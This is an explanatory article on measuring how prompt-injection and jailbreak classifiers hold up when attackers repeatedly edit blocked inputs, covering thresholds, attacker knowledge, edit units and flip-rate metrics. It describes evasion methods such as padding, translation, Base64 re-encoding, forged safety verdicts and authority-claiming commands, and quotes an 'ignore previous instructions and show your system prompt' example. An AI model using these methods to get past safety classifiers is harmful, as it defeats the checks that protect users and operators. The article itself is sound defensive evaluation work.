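# Measuring how well prompt-injection and jailbreak classifiers withstand repeated input changes

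## What these classifiers do and why a fixed test set is not enough

Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs) often add a safety classifier, a second model that labels text going into or out of the LLM as malicious or benign. Researchers and vendors also call it a guardrail, a guard model, a detector or a safety judge. Most published figures for these classifiers come from a single run over a fixed collection of attacks and harmless texts. But an attacker whose message is blocked can reword it, reformat it or add to it and send it again, and a high score on the fixed collection gives little idea of how long the classifier will keep blocking these revised attacks.

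### Prompt injections and jailbreaks

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the public data sheet for a small classifier that anyone may apply to download, distinguishes two kinds of attack. A prompt injection manipulates untrusted data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries out unintended instructions. A jailbreak is a malicious instruction meant to override the model's built-in safety features. The page for the previous version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, gives a harmless example of each. The injection example is a polite aside asking the model to recommend one product over all others, which a seller might slip into a review that a shopping assistant will read. The jailbreak example tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and show its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer wrote.

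Sources disagree on where to draw the line. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of security risks for LLM applications, counts any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways as prompt injection, which covers both of Meta's groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classified jailbreaks as prompt injection in an earlier taxonomy. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification.

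This disagreement affects measurement because the definition determines which verdicts count as errors. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the first version's separate injection label after finding that detecting injections so broadly wasn't useful. Under the new definition, the classifier arguably no longer needs to catch the sentence about the product, since it doesn't try to override anything. A test that counts the sentence as a miss would then be measuring a difference in definitions.

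### From text to verdict

A classifier can check text at several points in a system. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an input guardrail, which reads the user's query before the model does, from an output guardrail, which reads the model's response together with the query. In an agent, a classifier can also read the results that tools return. Some products use several classifiers at once. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, for example, describes four independent judges in one pipeline. A classifier's position determines what an attacker can edit between attempts. An attacker controls all of a message they send but perhaps only one paragraph of a fetched web page, and can change the model's response only indirectly, by getting the model to write something else.

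The simplest arrangement is the one that Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe, and a single decision in it runs as follows.

1. The application passes one string of text to the classifier. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a longer text has to go in as segments.
2. The classifier computes a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The application compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that somebody fixed beforehand, say 0.50.
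4. Because 0.62 lies above 0.50, the verdict is "malicious" and the application blocks the text. With a score of 0.41 the verdict would have been "benign" and the text would have gone on to the model unchanged.

A classifier of this type keeps no memory between requests, so it classifies the tenth version of a blocked message without taking the earlier versions into account.

A classifier's score is easy to misread as the probability that a text is an attack. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a scanner built around Prompt Guard 2 blocked an invented file that looked like a secret key, with a score of 0.997. When the researchers ran Prompt Guard 2 directly on the file, it labeled the file benign with a score of 0.994, which was its confidence in that label, not the probability of injection. They could not tell whether the contradiction came from differences in text preparation or in the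 model's origin. The direction of the scale also varies. Cloudera's judges block a request when its score falls below the threshold.

The detection rate can also depend heavily on the threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents another small classifier and tests it on 60 attack prompts of one structured type, which received an average score of 0.05. The classifier caught none of them at a threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at a threshold of 0.03.

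Counting verdicts against the correct labels gives the standard error rates. Suppose a test set holds 200 malicious and 1,000 benign texts:

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Benign texts | 30 (false positives) | 970 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of malicious texts that the classifier flags (180 of 200, or 90%). The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious texts that it misses (20 of 200, or 10%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that it flags (30 of 1,000, or 3%).

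Many sources also give the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Because the AUC is not tied to a threshold, it can hide large differences in recall at a given FPR. Meta reports that on English text, the AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998 between the first Prompt Guard and the second, while recall at an FPR of 1% rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

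### Three kinds of classifier

Prompt Guard 2 is one of the small trained models. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), both built by Meta on open language models from Microsoft. On a data-centre chip, the larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller takes 19.3. Meta also anticipated some repeated input changes and modified how the model splits text into tokens to resist inserted spaces and broken-up words.

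The second kind uses a full language model as a judge. Developers can either prompt a general model or tune one for the purpose, as Meta did with Llama Guard, whose recent versions have 8 or 12 billion parameters. She et al. used OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss models as classifiers by giving them the same classification prompt as Llama Guard. Such a judge receives the suspicious text as part of its own prompt, which exposes it to the same influences as the model it protects. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages to a query changed some verdicts.

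It can be difficult to get a score from such a judge. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five general-purpose judges through a commercial service that did not return the models' internal probabilities. They instead prompted each judge to include a probability in its answer, which they concede is weaker evidence of the model's confidence.

JEV, a product of the company TypeSafe AI, is an example of the third kind, a judge that writes no text and returns only probabilities. The developer defines questions in advance, and JEV gives a probability for every possible answer. Each question may be yes/no, a choice among up to 255 options or a rating on two to ten levels. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe aims to train JEV so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A developer would still have to check this on their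 own texts.

TypeSafe's published recipe then applies two thresholds. A probability of at least 0.35 sends a message to human review, and one of at least 0.70 blocks it (or, for self-harm, routes it to a support path). A severity rating of 2 or more turns a review into a block. Because there are more than two outcomes, a tester has to decide what counts as a changed verdict. A message that drops from "block" to "review" escapes the automatic block but still goes to human review. Li and colleagues count an evasion only when a blocked message reaches "pass".

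### What the attacker can see

How an attacker changes a text depends on what the classifier returns after each attempt. NIST (2025) sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker obtains only the final label or also a score.

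Suppose a classifier blocks messages that score above 0.50, and an edit lowers a message's score from 0.97 to 0.56. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets "blocked" both times and cannot tell that the edit helped, so finding a version that passes is largely trial and error. If the score is visible, the attacker can see that the edit helped and build on it.

An attacker who has the weights (the learned parameters) can also calculate how the score responds to changes in the text, working on a private machine without sending the operator any queries. According to NIST, the main challenges in attacking language systems are that a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, and that the edited text must still mean what the attacker wants.

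Li and colleagues apply these levels of attacker knowledge to JEV, a commercial product. The least informed attacker sees only what happens to the message. The next also knows which questions JEV answers, which is easy to learn because TypeSafe publishes them. Li and colleagues treat this level as the realistic default. The best informed attacker buys access to JEV, at $0.042 per million input tokens, and searches for attacks offline. An operator of Prompt Guard 2 is in a worse position, because hiding the score helps little if the attacker can obtain the same model and read the score there. Edit counts from testers who saw only verdicts are therefore not directly comparable with counts from testers who saw scores.

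### What a single pass over fixed texts can show

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran 15 defences over a broad collection of public datasets in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, which gives the fullest picture of what fixed test sets can and cannot measure. They trained four simple classifiers and tested them on two sets: 11,387 texts from the same sources as the training data, and 10,703 texts from sources not used in training. Recall was lower on the unfamiliar sources for all four. It fell from 0.963 to 0.910 for a model built on DeBERTa, the family behind Prompt Guard 2, and from 0.917 to 0.747 for one built on the older BERT. A random forest, a much cruder method that used only single words, dropped from 0.618 to 0.396.

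Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, showed little of this. On the unfamiliar texts, the random forest and a GPT-2 classifier both had an accuracy of 0.979, although the random forest caught 40% of the attacks and the GPT-2 classifier caught 76%. Only 376 of the 10,703 texts were attacks, so missing most of them barely lowered accuracy.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public datasets represent the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case small classifiers are competitive with LLM-based defences while using a fraction of the computation, or the LLM-based defences do generalise better, but the data to demonstrate it are not yet available. Both possibilities concern the breadth of the collection, and testing on a broader one would still run each classifier on each text only once. Some of the attack texts came from GCG, an automated search that appends optimised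 strings to a request. That search was run against the language model Vicuna-13B, so a classifier like the DeBERTa one was tested on strings that nobody had adjusted to get past it.

Headline figures can also be too high when the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of LLMs, using 18 datasets. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out texts from the datasets it was trained on, but only 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising which dataset a text came from. The gap may be a different size for commercial products, but many evaluations test in the same flawed way.

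Leaving out whole datasets fixes that flaw but still involves no attacker. Fomin describes the method as a measure of fixed shifts in the data that complements tests with adaptive attacks. Shire and Kim state that the attacker in their benchmark gets no feedback and does not adapt.

It is hard to quantify how much worse defences perform when attackers adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that let few fixed attacks succeed had attack success rates of up to 50.0% against adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks only 40, from a subset that the researchers describe as vulnerable, so the gap partly reflects the choice of cases. It is still believable that adaptive attacks succeed more often, and this agrees with NIST's remark that researchers in this field have a history of testing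 defences against weak attackers, only for stronger ones to break them.

### Equal recall, different results after ten edits

An invented example shows what the fixed set misses. Classifiers A and B each receive 100 malicious seed prompts, the original texts before any editing. Each flags 90, so both have 90% recall, and we assume their FPRs are also equal. A tester then makes ten successive edits to each flagged prompt, using the same rules for both classifiers. After each edit, the tester counts how many prompts each classifier has flagged in every version so far.

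| Edits made | Still flagged by A | Still flagged by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 89 | 71 |
| 3 | 86 | 52 |
| 10 | 81 | 36 |

One possible cause is that A gave most of the seed prompts scores near 0.95 and B gave them scores near 0.55, with both thresholds at 0.50. Recall depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so it would not show this difference. Another possible cause is that a single edit moves one classifier's score much further than the other's. A classifier that flagged every text would beat both A and B on robustness, so a robustness figure should be reported with a false-positive rate.

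Such a table shows both how many verdicts change within a given number of edits and how many edits it takes to change them. Within ten edits, 9 of 90 verdicts change for A and 54 of 90 for B, and 19 of B's change after a single edit. A third classifier might also lose 54 of its 90 by the tenth edit but none before the ninth, and anyone trying to get past it would have to work much harder for the same result.

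## What counts as an edit

The ten edits in the example above could have been ten changed letters or ten new paragraphs. A count of edits is meaningful only if the tester specifies the unit, which is the amount of change that counts as one edit.

### Units of change

| Unit | One edit | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Change, add or remove one letter, space or symbol | Almost none, until the text becomes hard to read |
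| Word | Replace, add or remove one word | Finding a word that keeps the meaning |
| Sentence | Add, remove or reword one sentence | Writing it, by hand or with a language model |
| Added block | Insert a passage and leave the rest alone | A longer message, which an application may refuse or charge more for |
| Translation or re-encoding | Put the whole text into another language or notation | One run of a tool, but the target model must still understand the result |
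| Whole rewrite | Write a new text with the same aim | The most writing, plus a check that the aim survived |

Edit counts can't be converted from one unit to another. Ten character edits may all fall within two words, while ten word edits replace most of a twelve-word message. Ten added sentences leave every original word in place. Translations don't accumulate, because a tenth translation replaces the ninth.

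The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Li and colleagues padded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, and at most 5% of the requests that a judge had blocked then got through. Adding a single sentence that made the request look less serious got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past JEV, though passing such a message is not necessarily a mistake. The padding result is weaker evidence than it seems because the requests chosen for being close to JEV's threshold turned out to be farther from it than the others. Still, a unit based on length alone would rank padding as the larger edit, even though the added sentence had more effect.

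Translating a request can take more than one run of a tool. When Li and colleagues had a language model translate the requests into Chinese, it refused some of them, and they had to try other models. The translated versions got 8% to 14% of blocked requests past the six judges. Results varied more between re-encodings. When the requests JEV had blocked were written in Base64, a notation that writes any data as plain letters and digits, JEV let 10% of them through. It let none through when look-alike characters replaced some of the letters. "One re-encoding" is therefore too vague a unit without the name of the encoding.

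### Edit distance

Levenshtein distance is the usual measure of how far apart two texts are. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A tester can count these operations in characters or in words.

- "The shops open at nine" needs two character operations: insert an "s" after "shop" and delete the "s" from "opens". In words it needs two substitutions, "shops" for "shop" and "open" for "opens".
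- "The gallery opens at nine" needs one word substitution. In characters it needs seven operations, because "shop" and "gallery" have no letters in common. Four letters have to be substituted and three inserted.

Character counts and word counts rank the versions in opposite order. An edit budget of three characters permits only the version with "shops", and a budget of one word permits only the version with "gallery".

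Testers often divide the distance by the length of the text, so that they can compare short texts with long ones. A common form is

d(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|),

where d is the distance between texts x and y, and |x| is the length of x in the same unit. The result runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common that the count can line up.

| Edited version | Characters | Normalised | Words | Normalised |
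|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shops open at nine | 2 | 2/22 = 0.09 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| The gallery opens at nine | 7 | 7/25 = 0.28 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Normalised distance is misleading when the attacker only adds text. If an attacker appends a 195-character note to a 50-character message, the normalised distance is 195/245, or 0.80, which suggests that little of the message is left even though all of it is still there. Appending the same note to a 5,000-character web page gives 195/5,195, or 0.04. Dividing by the length of the seed instead gives 3.9 for the short message, which can't be read as a share. For added text, it is clearer to report the lengths of the addition and the seed separately.

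Edit distance also works poorly for translations and full rewrites, because both score near the top of the scale no matter how faithfully they keep the meaning. Moving a paragraph from the start of a text to the end is one action for the attacker, but Levenshtein distance has no move operation, so it counts this as a long deletion and a long insertion.

### How earlier tests limited changes

Researchers worked on this problem for years with classifiers that sorted film reviews or news stories, and their attacks mostly swapped words. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 published attacks in one framework, which makes the attacks' limits easy to compare. One attack could change at most two words. Others could change 20%, 40% or 50% of the words, and some had a maximum Levenshtein distance of 30 characters. Many also used a separate model to score how close in meaning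 a replacement word or the whole edited sentence was to the original, and discarded anything below a threshold.

The framework reports the success rate next to the average percentage of words changed, which *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the modification rate. This rate has the same weakness as normalised distance. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, changed 18.7% of the words in single-sentence film reviews and 7.2% of the words in full-length ones, against the same type of classifier. The lower percentage can still mean more changed words. If a sentence has 20 words and a full review has 250, the attack changed about 4 words in the sentence and 18 in the review.

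The same group (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) also criticised how researchers applied these limits. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, they sorted the limits into four types: preserving meaning, preserving grammar, capping the character-level difference, and keeping a reader from suspecting a change. They then asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's edits preserved the text's meaning. The average rating was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

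Next they raised the similarity thresholds until human judges did agree, and added a grammar check. On single-sentence reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The type of classifier and the search procedure were unchanged, so nearly all of the apparent fragility came from the edits the testers had allowed. Success rates from this period are hard to interpret without the similarity thresholds, even if the paper gives the number of changed words.

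Loose limits also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had reported higher success than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, which creates new versions by combining the most promising earlier ones. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the older attack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues ran both attacks with TextFooler's limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler on 91.1%.

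### Steps taken and distance travelled

The distance between the seed and the final text doesn't tell us how much work lay between them. A search can replace a word, put the original back, try a different word and undo that too. After fifty such steps, the text may differ from the seed by two words. If x₀ is the seed and x₁ to xₙ are the successive versions, then

d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ).

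The left side is the net distance travelled, and the right side is the total length of the steps. They are equal only if no step undoes or shortcuts an earlier one.

Two searches can end at almost the same distance from the seed after very different numbers of queries. Under the same limits, TextFooler changed 18.9% of words and the genetic algorithm changed 17.2%, but TextFooler sent the classifier an average of 77 queries for each text and the genetic algorithm sent about 3,226. The percentage of changed words doesn't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to somebody defending a classifier.

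Many of the attacks in TextAttack are not allowed to change the same word twice, so the number of accepted changes stays close to the number of changed words. The distance still doesn't include the versions that the search tried and rejected.

The opposite problem is drift, where every step stays within the limit but the text moves further and further from the seed. This can happen when the limit compares each new version with the one just before it instead of with the seed, as the sentence-similarity limit does in the TextAttack implementation of TextFooler. Testers should state which text their limit uses for comparison, and should also measure the final version against the seed.

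### Separate edits, chains and feedback

Ten edits can also mean ten separate texts or one text with ten changes. With independent single edits, the tester applies the i-th edit, eᵢ, to the seed, x₀, so that xᵢ = eᵢ(x₀). In a cumulative chain, the tester applies each edit to the previous version, so that xᵢ = eᵢ(xᵢ₋₁), and the tenth version may carry all ten changes. The table for classifiers A and B in the previous section came from cumulative chains.

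The effects of single edits may not predict the effect of a chain, because edits can overlap or work against each other. Li and colleagues tried two kinds of forged safety verdict on phishing emails that JEV had flagged. One alone got 19% of the emails through, the other 24%, and both together 29%. If the two had worked independently, we would expect about 38%. But JEV had flagged only 62 emails, and the confidence interval for the pair (18% to 40%) overlaps most of the interval for the better single edit (15% to 35%), so it isn't clear that the second forgery added anything. On requests to a chat assistant, two other forgeries raised JEV's estimate that the text was a jailbreak by 0.15 and 0.10, so adding either one to a text that was close to passing would have moved it further from passing.

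The tester also chooses whether the classifier's answers influence the next edit. With a fixed schedule, the tester writes the list of edits in advance and gives every classifier the same edited texts, which makes the comparison clean and easy to repeat. With feedback, the next edit depends on the verdicts or scores so far, as it would for a real attacker who keeps getting blocked. This makes the test more realistic because the search fits the texts to each classifier's weak points, but the result also depends on how good the search is. A search can use feedback without chaining its edits. For example, it can use the results from ten blocked versions and still build the eleventh from the untouched seed.

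### What tests of 2025 and 2026 count

Recent tests of safety classifiers mostly count types of change rather than changed words. Li and colleagues count fifty variants in thirteen families, three of which are adaptive searches with no fixed text, and report success rates by variant. She and colleagues treat added context as the edit and compare the verdict with and without it. *Reflex-Guard* reports recall by attack type. At its default threshold, the classifier caught all 60 prompts with added token noise and all 100 re-encoded prompts, but none of the 60 structured prompts described earlier. Pooling the three types would give a recall of 73%, which mostly reflects how many prompts of each type the testers included.

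The largest of these single-edit tests is *JevAdvBench*, for which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 812 questions for JEV across 66 scenarios, such as sorting support tickets, moderating posts and checking an agent's work. They applied 12 types of edit to each question, making 9,744 variants. Each variant is the original clean request with exactly one edit. The edits are fixed in advance, so none depends on an earlier answer.

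A decision counts as flipped when it differs from JEV's decision on the clean request. Hu and colleagues also sent each clean request a second time, unchanged, to measure how many decisions flip without any edit.

| Edit | Median characters added | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None (same request again) | 0 | 1.0% |
| Word or spacing change in the question | 5 | 1.0% |
| Paraphrase of the question | 1 | 1.5% |
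| Unrelated note in the material | 187 | 2.2% |
| Two unrelated sentences around the question | 143 | 4.6% |
| Opinion in the material, by way of an analogy | 420 | 6.9% |
| Fake validation note | 102 | 8.1% |
| Command to ignore the rules | 81 | 8.9% |
| Command that claims authority | 108 | 10.1% |
| Outside observer's opinion in the material | 195 | 12.1% |

Each of these counts as one edit, although the median number of characters added ranges from 1 to 420. The plain opinion flipped more decisions than the version with an analogy, which was more than twice as long. The paraphrases add a median of one character because the new sentence is about as long as the old one, so added length badly understates how much of the sentence changed. The low rate for word and spacing changes mostly reflects spacing changes, since 739 of those 812 edits changed only the spacing.

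The location of an edit also mattered. Adding commands to the field that poses the question flipped 15.3% of decisions, compared with 2.6% for the field that defines the possible answers. Most of that gap came from multiple-choice questions. A test that counts edits in units such as "one added command" therefore needs to specify where the command was added so that others can repeat it.

The table leaves out three edit types that changed only the structure of the request. Two of them put extra text in fields that JEV doesn't recognise. Hu and colleagues found from the bills that none of these 1,624 requests was billed for more tokens than the clean version, so the service had almost certainly removed the text before the model could read it. Both types had flip rates of about 1%, the same as for no edit. Without checking the bills, a tester could easily have recorded this as robustness, so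 an edit should count only if it reaches the classifier.

Of the questions, 29.2% flipped under at least one of the nine edit types in the table. Each edit was tried separately, and the benchmark has no chained edits, so it can't be used to tell what nine edits to one text would do. The figure also isn't the rate at which attacks get past a safety filter, because most of the questions aren't about blocking attacks.

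Hu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound for an attacker who adapts, and a later version of the benchmark gives some idea of how much higher the rates could be. For most edit types, a language model proposes up to 24 edited questions per round after seeing how close earlier ones came to producing a wrong answer. Each edit still applies one change to the clean question. With this search, added opinions made JEV answer wrongly on 57.5% of questions, up from 12.1%. A separate character-level search succeeded on 24.1%, up from 1.0%. Feedback probably explains much of the rise, but its effect can't be separated from other changes to the benchmark. The later version counts only questions that JEV first answered correctly and edits that passed a review of whether the right answer had stayed the same. It also allows added text to contain misleading claims.

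## Flip rate: how many verdicts change

Hu and colleagues counted flips in both directions in their first test of JEV, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Other researchers use "flip rate" or a similar name for measures that count only some of the changes or divide by only some of the texts. The same verdicts can therefore give very different percentages.

### Four rates from one test

Suppose a tester sends 100 malicious seed prompts to a classifier, which flags 80 of them. The tester then edits every prompt and sends it again. The classifier now passes 24 of the 80 prompts it had flagged and flags 4 of the 20 it had passed.

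| | Flagged after editing | Passed after editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before editing | a = 56 | b = 24 | 80 |
| Passed before editing | c = 4 | d = 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Testers calculate at least four rates from such a table.

| Rate | Formula | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over all prompts | (b + c) / (a + b + c + d) | 28/100 = 28% | How often does editing change the verdict? |
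| Flip rate over flagged prompts | b / (a + b) | 24/80 = 30% | How often does editing get a blocked attack through? |
| Miss rate after editing | (b + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 40/100 = 40% | How many of the edited attacks get through? |
| Negative flip ratio | b / (b + c) | 24/28 = 86% | How many of the changes are for the worse? |

The flip rate over all prompts only compares the two verdicts for each prompt, so a tester can compute it without knowing the correct labels. But it counts a corrected mistake the same way as a new one. If 14 prompts had changed in each direction, the flip rate would still be 28%, and the classifier would miss the same number of attacks as before.

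Li and colleagues report the flip rate over flagged prompts and call it the attack success rate. They leave out prompts that the classifier already misses, since an attacker doesn't need to edit those. This is a reasonable measure of how well a classifier's detections withstand editing, but a classifier can get a low rate by flagging only the most blatant attacks. If it flags 30 of 100 attack prompts and 3 of those pass after editing, the rate is 10%, even though 73 of the 100 edited prompts get through (assuming that it flags no new ones).

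The miss rate after editing does include the attacks that the classifier never caught, so it comes closest to what an operator wants to know. It follows from the flips:

miss rate after editing = miss rate before editing + (b − c) / (a + b + c + d).

In the example, that is 20% + 20% = 40%. Without the earlier miss rate, a reader can't tell whether 40% comes from a classifier that is easy to evade or from one that caught few attacks to begin with.

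The negative flip ratio comes from She and colleagues, who call a change from a right verdict to a wrong one a negative flip and the reverse a positive flip. A change from flagged to passed is negative for a malicious text but positive for a benign one, because it removes a false alarm. The ratio is the share of flips that are negative, so it doesn't show how many verdicts flipped, and 6 negative flips out of 7 would also give 86%.

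All four results assume that the edited version always replaces the seed prompt. An attacker would keep the seed whenever an edit made detection more likely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, keeps the original text among the candidates and chooses the one with the lowest attack score, which eliminates positive flips. In the example, the 4 newly flagged prompts would still pass in their original form, so the flip rate over all prompts would drop to 24% and the miss rate would rise to 44%.

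With more than two labels, a verdict can also change from one wrong label to another. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) gives an example, though it covers general language models rather than safety classifiers. The same type of edit flipped about 19.5% of each model's answers for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong labels. Accuracy could also have fallen less for Qwen if more of its wrong answers became right, because these offset the right answers that became wrong.

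### Harmless documents as an edit

She and her colleagues calculated several of these rates for a single kind of edit. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents related to the user's query and adds them to the prompt. If the classifier reads the whole prompt, its input includes text around the query that the user didn't write, even when nobody is attacking.

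The test used 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. Five classifiers labelled every query twice, once alone and once with five passages retrieved for it from English Wikipedia. The classifiers were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The correct label was the same both times because the passages were harmless and the query was still there.

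The passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five classifiers. On average, 72% of the flips were negative and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 had both the highest flip rate (24%) and the highest negative flip ratio (90%). By the formula above, its miss rate must have risen by about 19 points, roughly half the combined rise for all five classifiers, so the averages describe individual classifiers poorly.

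She and colleagues also tested the five as output classifiers, on 54,179 responses that eight language models had written to the harmful queries. Each classifier judged the same response twice, once with the original query and once with passages added to the query. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts flipped, with a range from 5% to 15%. The responses had no correct labels, so the researchers labelled 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% were negative. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, but these figures are rough because the sample included only 30 flips for each classifier.

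The models' stability ranking was different for queries and responses. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on queries but the least stable on responses. Among the Llama Guards, version 3 was the most stable on queries and version 4 the least, and this order was reversed on responses. A model's flip rate on queries evidently does not predict its flip rate on responses.

The researchers tried one, three, five, eight and ten passages, and a single passage already caused most of the flips. On responses, the flip rate of the smaller gpt-oss model rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

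The direction of the flips changed much more. As the number of passages went from one to ten, the negative flip ratio on queries rose from 50.4% to 75.1% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4. With a constant flip rate of 20%, the miss rate would rise by about 2 points at a ratio of 55.1%, because the positive flips nearly cancel the negative ones, and by about 18 points at 94.7%.

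The relevance of the retrieved passages had a mixed effect. Replacing them with random passages lowered the flip rate on queries for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models but raised it for the other two models. A different retrieval method lowered the rates but still left a substantial number of flips.

The researchers also tested 1,569 safe queries, chosen from benchmarks of harmless questions that classifiers tend to flag. The flip rate was about 14%, but only 33% of these flips were negative, because most of them removed false alarms. Together with the results on harmful queries, this suggests that the passages push verdicts towards "safe", whatever the query. The negative flip ratio therefore depends heavily on the mix of harmful and safe queries in the test. With equal numbers of each, these averages would give a ratio of about 50%, which would look like random instability and hide the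 push towards "safe".

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved passages. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five input classifiers but raised the negative flip ratio for four. A lower flip rate may not be an improvement if the negative flip ratio rises. For example, if a classifier's flip rate falls from 10% to 8% while its negative flip ratio rises from 70% to 90%, its miss rate increases by 6.4 points instead of 4.

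### Verdicts that change without an edit

She and her colleagues ran their classifiers at temperature 0, where a language model always picks the most likely next token. They did not report the self-flip rate, which is the number of verdicts that changed when the same text was sent again, divided by the number of repeats. One would expect this rate to be zero at temperature 0.

A language model can change its verdict even when its input stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent the same material ten times to each of four commercial models acting as judges at temperature 0. The judges were rating and comparing answers, not looking for attacks. When they had to choose between two answers, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending mainly on the judge. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects it is the way cloud servers process many customers' requests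 together. This can change the order of additions inside the model, and therefore the rounding, and a tiny difference is enough to flip a verdict when the two options are almost equally likely.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues measured the self-flip rate on safety decisions. They re-sent 200 moderation requests and 200 emails to each system twice, unchanged, and counted how often the resulting action differed from the original.

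| System | Moderation requests | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues give a range of 4.0% to 8.6% for the language-model judges in their text. Seven of the ten values in the table fit that range, but the three GLM judges' flip rates on emails fall below it. JEV is stable partly because of the rules that turn its answers into an action. Its severity score changed on 75.0% of the repeats but very rarely crossed the threshold. Comparing scores instead of actions would have made JEV look highly unstable.

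Li and colleagues argue that an attack success rate of 5% means nothing against a judge that flips 8% of its verdicts without any attack, while the same 5% against JEV comes entirely from the attack. I think this is roughly right, but the two percentages count different things, so comparing them takes an extra step.

Two runs on the same text are interchangeable, so a change from flagged to passed is as likely as the reverse. If a judge flags 80 of 100 malicious prompts and has a self-flip rate of 8%, we expect 4 prompts to change from flagged to passed on a second run and 4 to change the other way. The first 4 are 5% of the 80 flagged prompts, which gives an apparent success rate of 5% without any edits. At a self-flip rate of 1%, the apparent success rate would be 0.6%, so most of a measured 5% would come from the edits.

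Li and colleagues found that adding a justification to harmful requests got 6% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra. They call the effect small but real because its confidence interval excludes zero. But with a self-flip rate of 7.5% and 79 of 100 harmful requests flagged, noise alone could produce almost 5%. The noise rate may be lower, since the self-flip rate also covers benign requests and changes between "block" and "review". Even so, the 6% should be compared with the rate expected from noise, not with zero.

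The same reasoning helps with She and colleagues' missing baseline. Noise raises the flip rate over all prompts, but on average it doesn't change the miss rate, and about half of the flips it causes are negative. Noise therefore doesn't easily explain a negative flip ratio of 72% and a 7.3-point rise in the miss rate. But it could account for a large share of the flips for the classifier with a flip rate of only 3%.

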